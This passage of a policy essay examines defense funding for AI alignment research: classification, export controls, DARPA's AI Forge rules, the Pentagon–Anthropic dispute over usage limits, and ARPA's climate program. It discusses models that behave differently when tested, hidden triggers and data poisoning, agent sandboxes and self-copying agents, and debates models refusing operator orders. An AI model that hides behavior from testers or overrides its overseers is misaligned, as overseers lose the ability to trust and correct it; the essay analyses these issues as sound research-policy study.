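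Neither arrangement guarantees lasting support. British ministers created AISI without an act of Parliament, so a later government could change its purpose as quickly as Kyle tried to change the Turing Institute's. DOT&E had a stronger legal position but still lost most of its staff. The Alignment Project's outside funders may offer some protection that neither office had, if they would keep paying after the British government stopped.

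## What classification and eligibility rules would cost

A host can control which research it funds, who works on it, and who may read the results. American rules restrict research to different degrees, from work that anyone may publish to work that only people with security clearances may see.

Suppose a university team wants to train a probe to find out whether a language model's internal activity shows that it has recognized a test. TrojAI's researchers used similar probes to spot hidden behavior. The team needs to get access to a model, run experiments, share its code, publish, and let outsiders repeat the work. It consists of a professor in charge who is a US citizen, a postdoctoral researcher with permanent residence, a doctoral student from India on a student visa, and a collaborator at a national laboratory. A group in Toronto wants to replicate the result.

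### Fundamental research and the 1985 directive

The most open level is fundamental research, which has had special protection since President Reagan signed NSDD-189 in September 1985. That directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community." The definition leaves out proprietary research and product development.

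The directive came out of a dispute over Soviet bloc spying at American universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, led by Dale Corson and sponsored by the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation, found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. Reagan's policy was to keep fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." Under it, an agency that wants to control the results has to classify them, and it is supposed to decide whether to do so before it awards the money.

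*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in Physics Today, called the directive a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that it had a loophole. The directive does allow restrictions set by statute, so export-control law can still apply.

At this level the example study can go through all five steps. DARPA's *Public Release* exempts papers on unclassified fundamental research from review before publication, although press releases still need approval. The team could post its code and paper, and the Toronto group could start the next day. But the government alone decides whether a project counts as fundamental research. If a proposal doesn't qualify, DARPA can work with the team to change the plan until it does, or the team can accept restrictions.

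DARPA also screens the people on fundamental research awards for ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Reviewers compare each key researcher's jobs, funding and affiliations with a Pentagon risk matrix. They may ask for changes, or deny the award if the university can't or won't make them. Adding a key researcher partway through an award means another review. DARPA says it does not collect information on race or national origin for this purpose. Sternstein (2026) reported in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that experts worried AI vetting could misread research partnerships and miss real espionage unless people made the final decision.

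### Approval before publication

Contracts for work outside the fundamental category usually have an approval clause. DARPA's version forbids the team to share any information it develops, except with its sub-awardees, until DARPA's Public Release Center agrees in writing. Teams should ask at least three weeks ahead. The Pentagon's general clause, *Disclosure of Information* (DFARS, 2016), covers any unclassified information about the contract or a related program, and contractors must apply at least 10 business days ahead. A university working as a subcontractor has to send its request through the main contractor.

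The example team could still get its model and run its experiments, but it would have to wait for approval before sharing code or publishing. A three-week wait is tolerable for a finished paper. It is harder to manage when a conference reviewer asks for a new experiment and gives the team a week to reply, because the new result needs approval too. The Toronto group could see early results only if it became a sub-awardee.

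Refusing publication would do more damage than delaying it, especially if refusals depended on the results. Suppose ten teams try probes like this one and five succeed. If the sponsor approves four of the successes and one of the failures, the published success rate will be 80% when the true rate is 50%. Even if a sponsor approved everything, readers would have no way to know that it had.

Some universities keep restricted research out of ordinary departments. Widder and colleagues describe a Carnegie Mellon policy that, by default, requires the university to be free to publish the military research it accepts. The university carries out restricted projects in separate "semi-autonomous units" and allows them in academic departments only by exception. Doctoral students need publications and a thesis that people can read, so they benefit from this policy even if their department loses a contract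 because of it.

### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), the category covers information that the government creates or holds, or that others create or hold on its behalf. The category replaced the various markings that agencies had made up for themselves.

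The example team would probably not handle any controlled unclassified information (CUI) if it studied a public model with its own test questions. That would change if the Army supplied logs showing where its self-driving trucks had failed, or a model trained on its maintenance records. These materials would make the study more realistic, but the team would need to keep them on computers that met a federal security standard.

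The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), which represents research computing groups at 112 universities and national laboratories, told the Pentagon in an August letter that the standard fits research computing poorly. It is written for offices of desktop computers, whereas researchers run large jobs on shared clusters. According to CASC (2026), universities have moved the controlled work onto isolated "enclave" machines and blocked connections to other networks while someone is using them. A researcher in the enclave therefore can't reach the cluster, outside data or a collaborator's system in the same session.

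This would affect the experiments most. To train a probe, the team has to run many inputs through a model and record its internal activity, a job suited to a cluster. The team could buy more computing for the enclave, but CASC notes that defense projects are on average a small share of a university's research, so few grants would share the cost. Some universities also build a second login system just for controlled work. CASC thinks this system is likely to get less scrutiny than the main one, so it may not even improve security.

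CASC was answering a Pentagon request for complaints about compliance costs, its members would gain from looser rules, and its letter does not measure how much time anyone lost. But the Pentagon shares some of the concern. In July 2026 it suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification program, citing "prohibitive compliance costs" (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). The suspension reduces paperwork costs, but contractors must still assess themselves and protect the information, so the enclave stays disconnected from the cluster.

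These rules mostly don't apply to fundamental research. COGR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification 2.0* (2025), a guide from an association of research universities, describes such research as generally outside the certification program. Contracting rules proposed in June 2026 would exclude fundamental research from the definition of controlled unclassified information (CUI) across the government, according to EDUCAUSE, a higher-education technology association.

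### Export controls

Export controls apply no matter who pays for a study, even if the money is a philanthropic grant. They also apply inside the United States. Lawfare explains that under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in an American laboratory counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, according to an older guide, *Deemed Exports*, so the rule could affect the example team's doctoral student but not its postdoc.

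The rules exempt the published results of fundamental research, but BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers the rules, does not extend the exemption to controlled technology released to researchers for use in their work. If a company lent the team a model with export-controlled weights, the student might need a license to work on it even though the whole team could publish its findings. If the team or the company later decided to keep some results proprietary, those results could also come under the controls.

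On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later Commerce exempted some trusted partners' use of Mythos, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply and that the models were offline for 18 days.

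An 18-day outage would take up about 5% of a 12-month project's schedule and would stop both the citizen professor's and the student's experiments. A lasting license requirement would be worse for the student, who might have to leave the project, and for the Toronto group, which could not replicate a result on a model it was not allowed to use.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its source code or underlying technology, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The withdrawal left it unclear whether Commerce could issue such an order again. Controls on model weights have loosened since then. Hamamoto (2026) notes that a rule of November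 19 formally rescinded the previous administration's AI export rule and removed its category for model weights.

The team could reduce its exposure by studying a model with public weights, because research on publicly available information is generally exempt. The team and the Toronto group would then each have their own copy, and nobody could cut off their access. But the best public models lag behind the best closed ones, and the team may need to study models that are better at recognizing tests.

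### Classified work

If the work is classified, only people with clearances and a need for the information may see it. Clearances normally go to US citizens, so the example team would lose its student and postdoc. The professor and the laboratory collaborator could continue in a secure facility, using whatever computing it had. They could share code and results with other cleared groups, but not with Toronto.

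A project that starts in the open could later be classified. NSDD-189 directs agencies to review research awards for possible classification before making them and periodically afterward. Classification is unlikely for a study of a public model, but it is easier to imagine for research that reveals how to make a deployed military system misbehave.

The restrictions affect the study's five steps differently:

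| Level | Model access | Experiments | Sharing code | Publishing | Outside replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | Open | Open, after screening of key researchers | Open | Open | Open |
| Approval clause | Open | Open | Waits for approval | Waits for approval, which may not come | Waits for publication |
| CUI | Protected computers only | Slower | Only what the agency releases | Only what the agency releases | Stops if the model or data cannot leave |
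| Export controls | License may be needed for the student | Same limit | Open if the code is fundamental research | Open if the results are fundamental research | May stop for foreign groups |
| Classified | Cleared staff only | Secure facilities | Cleared groups only | Cleared readers only | Cleared groups only |

### AI Forge's rules

AI Forge accepts only fundamental research and expects teams to release what they make under a permissive open-source license. GovSignals lists Apache 2.0 as the preferred license, with equivalents allowed if the government approves. Anyone may use, change or sell software under such a license, so the Toronto group could download the example team's probe and run it. The open-source requirement may be the program's most valuable rule for alignment research, because the field depends on people checking each other's work.

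AI Forge's eligibility rules are stricter. Only citizens and permanent residents can lead projects. Every foreign participant must submit a justification form, a second online form and two identity documents, and be approved before taking part in the pitch phase. The program counts permanent residents as foreign participants, although export law exempts them. The example team's postdoc, a permanent resident, could therefore lead a project but would have to file the foreign-participant paperwork.

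The student could join once approved. A researcher on an H-1B work visa could even be the technical lead if someone else held the title of principal investigator. In June, DARPA had expected to set a stricter rule, limiting all key research personnel to citizens and permanent residents.

The limit on leaders is hard to reconcile with DARPA's general policy. Under *Fundamental Research*, awards of this kind "will be free from publication restrictions, export controls and citizenship requirements." The policy allows exceptions where national security requires control, but AI Forge's public rules include no reason for one.

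The limit's effect depends on who does the research. American AI laboratories rely heavily on people from abroad, and DARPA acknowledges the "multi-national demographic" of its university partners in the same policy. Students and postdocs can mostly still take part, though they face paperwork and some uncertainty. The rule is harder on newly hired professors, who often start on work visas. A professor in that position with a good idea about deception would have to find an eligible colleague to lead the project, and may reasonably prefer a funder without this rule.

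National laboratories cannot take part, and neither can other federally funded research centers or the university-affiliated centers that do much of the Pentagon's restricted work, so the example team would lose its collaborator. Excluding these centers reserves the money for universities, but it also excludes people who could later bring a method into classified settings, although they can still use the code once it is public.

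The program may not stay entirely open. In its June request to universities, DARPA described the program as fundamental research but asked whether each university could support classified research and work on controlled unclassified information (CUI). DARPA may only have wanted to know what each university could do. But a successful probe would eventually need a trial on a military system, and the follow-on contract for that trial could require approval before publication.

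### What the Cold War record shows

The military helped pay for the first computer weather forecasts, but the scientists published their work, and groups abroad built on it. The British team that described its climate model mostly in internal memos is nearly forgotten.

That comparison is the best evidence in the history of climate modeling of how closed work harms a field, but it rests on historians' accounts of a few groups. The groups also differed in staff, computers and leadership, so the memos may explain only part of the difference. The British team's experience shows the effects of not publishing, rather than the effects of classification imposed by an agency. Historians can study secret research only if someone opens the records, so a classified group that flourished, with good internal reviewers and plenty of money, could be missing from the historical record.

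Corson's panel concluded that an enemy gains very little from open research, which supports publishing. But the panel was describing the early 1980s, when much of what the Soviet Union wanted was hardware and manufacturing skill that a journal article could not convey. A stolen AI model is a file, and whoever has it can run it without learning how to build it. NSDD-189 acknowledged that "a more significant problem may well develop" as universities, industry and government worked more closely together.

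### What deserves protection

The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights. Someone with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards by further training, or search for attacks on it for months without the developer noticing. If the military has trained the model on its own data, an enemy might also recover some of that data from the weights. A team can publish a paper about its probe without releasing the weights of the model it studied, although replication is harder without them.

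Test questions also need protection, for scientific reasons as much as military ones. Like the Pentagon's operational testers, the example team needs some questions that developers have not seen. If it posts every question, the next generation of models may be trained on them and would then recognize the test.

Some results would help attackers directly. The general finding that stickers can fool vision models is useful to everyone, but the exact sticker that makes a particular Army system mistake a tank for a school bus would mainly help an enemy disguise its tanks. The June order on Anthropic's models reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. A team that finds such a flaw has good reason to tell the developer first and withhold the details until it is fixed. That isn't a reason to withhold the paper forever, because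 other developers may have the same weakness without knowing it.

Access is a better reason for alignment researchers to accept some secrecy. The Pentagon runs models on classified networks, where a model that pursues the wrong goal could do more harm than an ordinary chatbot error such as an invented citation. CNAS found little research on whether a military setting makes models misbehave more often. Testing this with realistic orders, maps and intelligence would require researchers with security clearances. If alignment researchers refuse to get cleared, people who may not know what to look for will do the testing.

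### Who can check the work

The main cost of secrecy is that fewer people can find mistakes. If a study has an error, and each of $n$ independent groups that examine it has probability $q$ of noticing, then

$$P(\text{someone finds the error}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each outside group has a 10% chance of finding the error, twenty groups would find it 88% of the time, and two cleared groups with the same chance would find it 19% of the time. But the cleared groups might have the original model and data, which outsiders often lack. If that access raised their chance to 50% each, the two groups would find the error 75% of the time, almost as often as twenty outside groups.

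A small cleared community can check its work fairly well if it has full access and its members are independent. Independence is harder to achieve, because two contractors that trained at the same agency, use its software and want its next contract will tend to miss the same errors, so the second adds little. By contrast, the Berkeley team that found TaxiNet's trouble with shadows had not built the system. A closed program would have to arrange for such outsiders deliberately, whereas publication brings in some without that effort.

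TrojAI kept its triggers secret but allowed outside checking through a public leaderboard. The example team could similarly publish its code and error rates, and run other groups' probes on a set of test questions that it keeps private because publishing them would spoil them. This works less well for classified models, because even an error rate can help an enemy decide how much effort to put into an attack.

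Companies already impose considerable secrecy on alignment research, and they keep the weights and training data of their leading models private. NSDD-189 doesn't protect a company's own researchers, because it expressly separates fundamental research from proprietary work. A company can withhold an embarrassing result without giving a reason, much as a sponsoring agency can under an approval clause. The company may fear losing sales, while the agency may fear that an enemy will exploit the flaw.

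An alignment researcher with a DARPA award for fundamental research may be freer to publish than one employed by an AI company. But the award doesn't give access to the company's models, and a professor who needs to study their internals may have to promise confidentiality. DARPA promises AI Forge teams access to frontier models, and the terms of that access could affect openness as much as the program's license does. Classified research on a commercial model would be subject to both government and company secrecy.

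DARPA's rules allow a university's part of a project to remain fundamental research while the main contractor works under restrictions. The example team could then develop its probe on a public model, publish everything, and let a cleared contractor try it on a military one. The students could still use the work in their theses, and the Army would get its test. But if the probe fails on the military model, the contractor may not be allowed to tell the team why, or even that it failed. The team would then keep improving the method, and other laboratories would keep using it, without knowing its most important result.

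## How military missions change the research questions

A team with a DARPA award for fundamental research can publish whatever it finds, but DARPA decides which questions to fund, and military needs can influence that decision. Program managers favor projects whose success they can test, and they may define alignment to fit a military task. Their superiors may also have decided that some risks are worth taking, which leaves little reason to fund research into whether to take them.

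### Projects that can pass an exam

George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that the agency still uses to assess every proposed program. In paraphrase, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* has researchers answer these:

1. What do you want to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and where do they fall short?
3. What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
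4. Who cares, and what would change if you succeeded?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will the work cost?
7. How many years does it need?
8. Which "exams," halfway and at the end, would show that it is working?

Any funder might ask most of these questions. The eighth causes the most trouble for alignment research. Suppose a team wants to know why the army truck's network learned to follow its lead vehicle instead of driving to the depot. An obvious exam would be to plant known wrong goals in 100 networks and count how many the team finds. The team would then spend its time on planted goals, because those are the ones it can score. Success on one set of artificial models can also carry over poorly to another, as it did for TrojAI's detectors.

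A better exam would have the team predict which way each new truck will turn when its lead vehicle leaves the route. Examiners could score the predictions without knowing the truck's goal in advance. This would work less well for a model that recognizes the exam and behaves differently during it.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection has already changed one field. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Senior faculty remembered a small field, centered on a few American institutions, in which DARPA provided "patient money" without requiring deliverables or a statement of work. Researchers built small demonstrations, which colleagues judged by whether a machine had done such a thing before. One interviewee said that after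 Anthony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001, the attitude was "show me the metrics. We're going to run these metrics every year."

Some interviewees regretted the change because ideas that did not score well immediately struggled to get funding. Gururaja and colleagues' main example is neural networks, which they say were in recession until 2011. If they are right, a funder that relied on yearly scores would have passed over the technology behind today's AI.

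The interviews are weaker evidence about DARPA's role. They record decades-old memories, mostly from people who had succeeded in the field. The field was also growing too large for researchers to judge one another's work informally, and statistical methods had made scoring easier. Researchers were already competing for higher scores on a shared dataset from 1993, eight years before Tether took over. Other interviewees credited earlier DARPA managers with the change. Widder and colleagues cite the study as showing that the Pentagon's switch to benchmarks "meaningfully affected" the field, but two of them also worked on the study, so the citation is not independent support. DARPA probably strengthened a trend that had several causes.

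Many interviewees also thought the benchmarks had helped the field. One said that comparing results "really brought people together to exchange ideas," and others said that measurement helped researchers abandon methods that were elegant but did not work. Alignment research could use some of this discipline. For example, saliency maps looked less convincing as explanations of game-playing agents after Atrey and colleagues turned those explanations into predictions and tested them.

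DARPA's tests are a problem mainly because DARPA sets them early and expects quick progress. Gururaja and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers first apply a new method to every task they can find, and only later examine its flaws, partly through interpretability research. A program manager who needs better scores every year will find it easier to fund the first stage.

### Alignment with a chosen decision-maker

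DARPA's In the Moment program has supported research on alignment in a narrower sense than most alignment researchers use. The work concerns medical triage, or deciding whom to treat first. Experienced medics can disagree about the right choice, so researchers cannot simply score an AI system on how often it is correct. Instead, they choose a kind of human decision-maker and measure how closely the system's choices match the ones that kind of person makes.

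*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a dataset for this purpose. The researchers used earlier studies and interviews with triage experts to identify six traits that affect people's decisions: attention to protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care for existing patients, moral desert (treating people according to what they deserve) and utilitarianism. They wrote scenarios in which each answer reflects a high or low level of a trait. The model receives a target, such as high risk aversion, and should choose the answer that fits it.

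For a target $t$, a simple measure of alignment is

$$A(t) = \frac{\text{number of scenarios where the model picks the answer labeled } t}{\text{number of scenarios}}$$

If every scenario has one high answer and one low answer, a model that ignores its target will make the same choices whichever target it is given, so its two scores must average 50%. A model that always follows its target will score 100% on both. Testing both targets therefore shows whether the model responds to instructions or only matches one decision-maker's preferences by chance.

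*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which the target changes who gets treated first. A thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The ordinary model treats the thief first. When a prompt tells it to give great weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit." This one example shows that a prompt can change a life-or-death decision, but not how reliably.

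A model can also be aligned in this sense with values that many people would reject. *DecisionFlow* (2025) tests models on high and low versions of all six traits, including low fairness. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model follows its target, but it does not show whether anyone should have chosen that target, and the patients have no say in the choice.

The larger difference is that everyone knows what the target is, while most alignment researchers worry about targets that nobody chose. A triage model might get a perfect score for attention to protocol because it learned to pick whichever answer mentions a rulebook. It would then fail the first time a bad answer mentioned one, just as the truck would fail when its lead vehicle left the route.

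The method could still be useful for alignment, because researchers could give a model the same triage scenarios with and without signs that it is being tested, and see whether it follows its target in both cases. It has also been used outside the military. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which acknowledges In the Moment funding, applies it to people choosing health insurance. DARPA's definition therefore did not keep researchers from civilian problems, but it did lead them to study how well a model follows a chosen set of values rather than how it might acquire others.

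### Speed ranked above alignment

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," and it uses reporting requirements and budgets to enforce that priority. The Department of War told its AI office to report monthly on how quickly its main AI projects are being deployed. The office must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and officials are to base future funding mainly on these two measures. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI can face a budget review. The strategy has no comparable measure of how often systems pursue the wrong goal. It calls for benchmarks of "model objectivity," but these concern ideological bias.

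Hegseth has since described barriers to AI adoption, including test and evaluation, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences," as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He has a point, because a late system can cost lives too. Whether to wait depends on the system. Let $p_0$ be the chance that it fails badly if the military deploys it now, and $p_1$ the chance after more alignment work. If $H$ is the harm from such a failure and $D$ is the cost of the delay, waiting is worthwhile when

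$$(p_0 - p_1)H > D$$

The strategy gives the same answer for a program that drafts routine memos as for an agent that could copy itself to outside computers. $H$ is small for the memo program, so the military should usually go ahead. For the agent, $H$ may be so large that even a small reduction in risk justifies months of delay.

The strategy does not forbid alignment research, and DARPA announced the AI Forge challenges several months after it. But the strategy makes some results less valuable. Alignment researchers can help estimate $p_0$ and $p_1$, and those estimates matter most to an official who might still decide to wait.

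### Safeguards that must not slow the mission

DARPA's first list of AI Forge challenges repeatedly requires that safeguards not impair the mission. Sandboxes for AI agents must guarantee containment "without degrading mission effectiveness." Tools that correct running agents must do so "without degrading mission performance." Defenses against attackers who adapt must also preserve mission performance. A group of agents should still achieve its main objectives after an enemy has subverted some of them.

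People often switch off safeguards that get in the way, so it makes sense to look for ones that interfere little with the work. But taken literally, DARPA's condition would rule out some worthwhile safeguards. Suppose a sandbox reduces an agent's success rate from 95% to 93% but prevents a serious leak of secrets once in every 1,000 tasks. The sandbox would fail the condition, even though many commanders would accept that tradeoff.

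DARPA does not apply the condition consistently. In discussing sandboxes, it accepts "real-world performance trade-offs." In another challenge, it calls for models that stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high, which is bound to slow some missions. A team can therefore propose a safeguard that modestly reduces performance, but may have to work harder to persuade the council that chooses the winners.

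In the report, DARPA is firmer about continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. It argues that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks," because periodic retraining may be too slow in a fast-changing fight. It openly acknowledges the risks, which include an enemy gradually corrupting the model through the data it learns from. DARPA wants methods that can tell an attack from an ordinary change in conditions and remove the effects of bad data without retraining the whole system.

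These are useful problems to solve, but the challenge leaves out the option of retraining the system every month and testing each new version. It also focuses on enemies, although a system can learn the wrong goal without one. If the army truck kept learning from trips behind a lead vehicle, it could pass every test while its goal was to reach the depot, then a month later learn to follow the lead vehicle instead. The earlier test results would no longer apply.

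### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest test so far of who decides what a military AI system may refuse to do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed a good deal of military work, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

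These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

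On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract language.

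#### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about democratic control. Voters elect a president, Congress writes the laws, and neither chose Anthropic to decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, which could be unworkable in combat. He also pointed out that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a Pentagon software vendor, had questioned the military's use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

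Michael also argued in his memo that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a war, leaving the Pentagon with a "black box controlled by a hostile party." The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might hide unwanted behavior in a future version.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said it could not "in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon was asking for. The company set limits on two uses of Claude, autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its main objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was unreliable, so better evidence could settle much of that disagreement. Testing could not settle the disagreement over surveillance, because Anthropic might still object if Claude worked perfectly.

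#### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. They reached opposite conclusions:

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on risks to national-security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's actions on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
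| Main ruling | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| View of the Constitution | The government violated free speech and due process | The secretary stayed within constitutional limits |

The California judge ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and the judge found no reason to think that a company arguing openly over contract terms would secretly sabotage one.

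The judge also faulted the Pentagon for not explaining why milder measures would not work, and for relying on a risk assessment by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. But the judge said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court gave the Pentagon more latitude. Its majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Both judges in the majority had raised the technology's unpredictability at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them,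 Neomi Rao, calling the model "a fundamental black box."

Both rulings can stand for now because they concern separate designations. Anthropic won in California, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

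Neither court gave a supplier the right to set limits on a military customer. Even under the California ruling, the Pentagon can refuse to buy a model that comes with restrictions. The courts disagree about what else the Pentagon may do to a company that sells such a model.

#### What the dispute means for researchers

The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, but said that Anthropic differed because the government did not trust it. Better interpretability could make trust matter less, because a buyer who could inspect a model for hidden behavior would not have to rely on the seller's good intentions. The dispute therefore gives the Pentagon a reason to fund interpretability research.

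A military mission also makes some alignment research look suspicious. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly train Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments." Some alignment researchers want to give models firm principles that hold even when a user objects, and a military buyer could see that work as sabotage. DARPA's public record shows no project rejected for this reason, but a professor who depends on a defense grant might avoid the subject anyway. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions were discouraging professional debate about the technology's risks.

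### Questions a mission host would fund or neglect

A defense agency would probably neglect research on when the military should delay or abandon a system. Such research could prevent an expensive failure, but the officials who would have to act on the findings are under orders to move faster. Researchers could still study narrower versions of the question, such as which test results should stop a deployment. Those would be easier to fund because they help an official make a decision without challenging the overall strategy.

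Defense programs are even less likely to study limits on what operators can make a model do. A perfectly obedient model could still help an official to spy on citizens, or carry out a lawful but terrible order. Alignment researchers disagree about whether a model should ever refuse such an order, since a model that overrides its operators is dangerous too. They need experiments on how to make refusals narrow, predictable and visible to the people in charge. The Pentagon wants models without such limits, so a civilian agency or a philanthropy is a more natural funder for this work.

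Companies also leave gaps in their research. An AI company has little reason to help customers find out whether it has hidden something in its model, but the Pentagon has good reason to want to know. IARPA funded years of work on hidden triggers through TrojAI before the dispute with Anthropic began. A defense agency is also likely to pay more than a company would for research on enemies who poison training data, agents that must keep secrets from one another, and failures that emerge only after a long operation. These problems matter to some commercial customers, but rarely enough for a company to make them a priority.

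Defense agencies can also pay for unwelcome findings about commercial products. A company that discovers its model behaves well only when tested may lose sales if it publishes the result, but a buyer can use the result to demand a better model. The Pentagon has less interest in such findings once it has deployed the model and told its troops to use it.

Some military-funded research could limit the military itself. If a university team publishes a method for finding loyalties that a developer has hidden in a model, anyone with access to the model's internals can also use it to look for loyalties that a government agency has put there.

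## How long defense funding lasts

Alignment researchers might accept a narrower set of questions in exchange for decades of funding. How much they need long-term funding depends on when AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. A one-year award can help with models already in use, but if the hardest problems take a generation to solve, funding has to continue after the first program manager leaves. The closest precedent is ARPA's climate program, which had the same host as AI Forge and a similarly indirect connection to combat.

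### ARPA's climate program

ARPA's Nile Blue program studied how human activity might change the climate. The journalist Sharon Weinberger, who wrote a history of DARPA, traces it to March 1971, when the Soviet Union set off three underground nuclear explosions to test a way of digging canals. Soviet planners wanted to turn north-flowing rivers southward, which could affect the Arctic Ocean and so the world's climate. ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, wanted models that could predict the effects.

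The explosions may have enlarged the program, but they did not start it. In *Climate Modification and National Security*, Rapp (1970) told a meteorology conference in September 1970 that the climate program at RAND, a research institute with close military ties, had been running for about a year. Rapp thought a deliberate attack on the American climate was possible but unlikely. He was more worried that another country would accidentally harm the American climate while trying to improve its own land, and he also mentioned burning fossil fuels. A security problem defined this broadly could justify research on almost any cause of climate change.

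RAND divided the work into nine projects. In one, researchers removed the Arctic ice from a two-level model of the atmosphere and compared the result with runs that kept it. They repeated the runs with random temperature errors to check that the difference was not just noise. Early results showed a real change in the average circulation 30 to 60 days later. Other projects covered oceans, clouds, past climates and better numerical methods. *Programming and the Climate Dynamics Project* (Cooper, Heiser and colleagues, 1974) describes running the models on five kinds of computer and using ARPA's network, a forerunner of the internet.

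John Perry, the Air Force meteorologist who managed Nile Blue, put $400,000 of its $3 million budget into studies of past climates, after a colleague argued that nobody could check the models without them. He also persuaded ARPA to drop the program's secrecy, which would have put off academics during the Vietnam War. Climate modeling also gave ARPA a reason to keep paying for ILLIAC IV, an early supercomputer whose costs were attracting scrutiny.

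Although the research was done openly, people disagreed about its purpose. The Texas Observer (1972) reported that the program's aims, as stated at Senate hearings that year, included detecting changes in the climate and finding ways to counter harmful ones. *Weather Modification and War*, from the activist magazine Science for the People, treated the same research as a step toward climate weapons.

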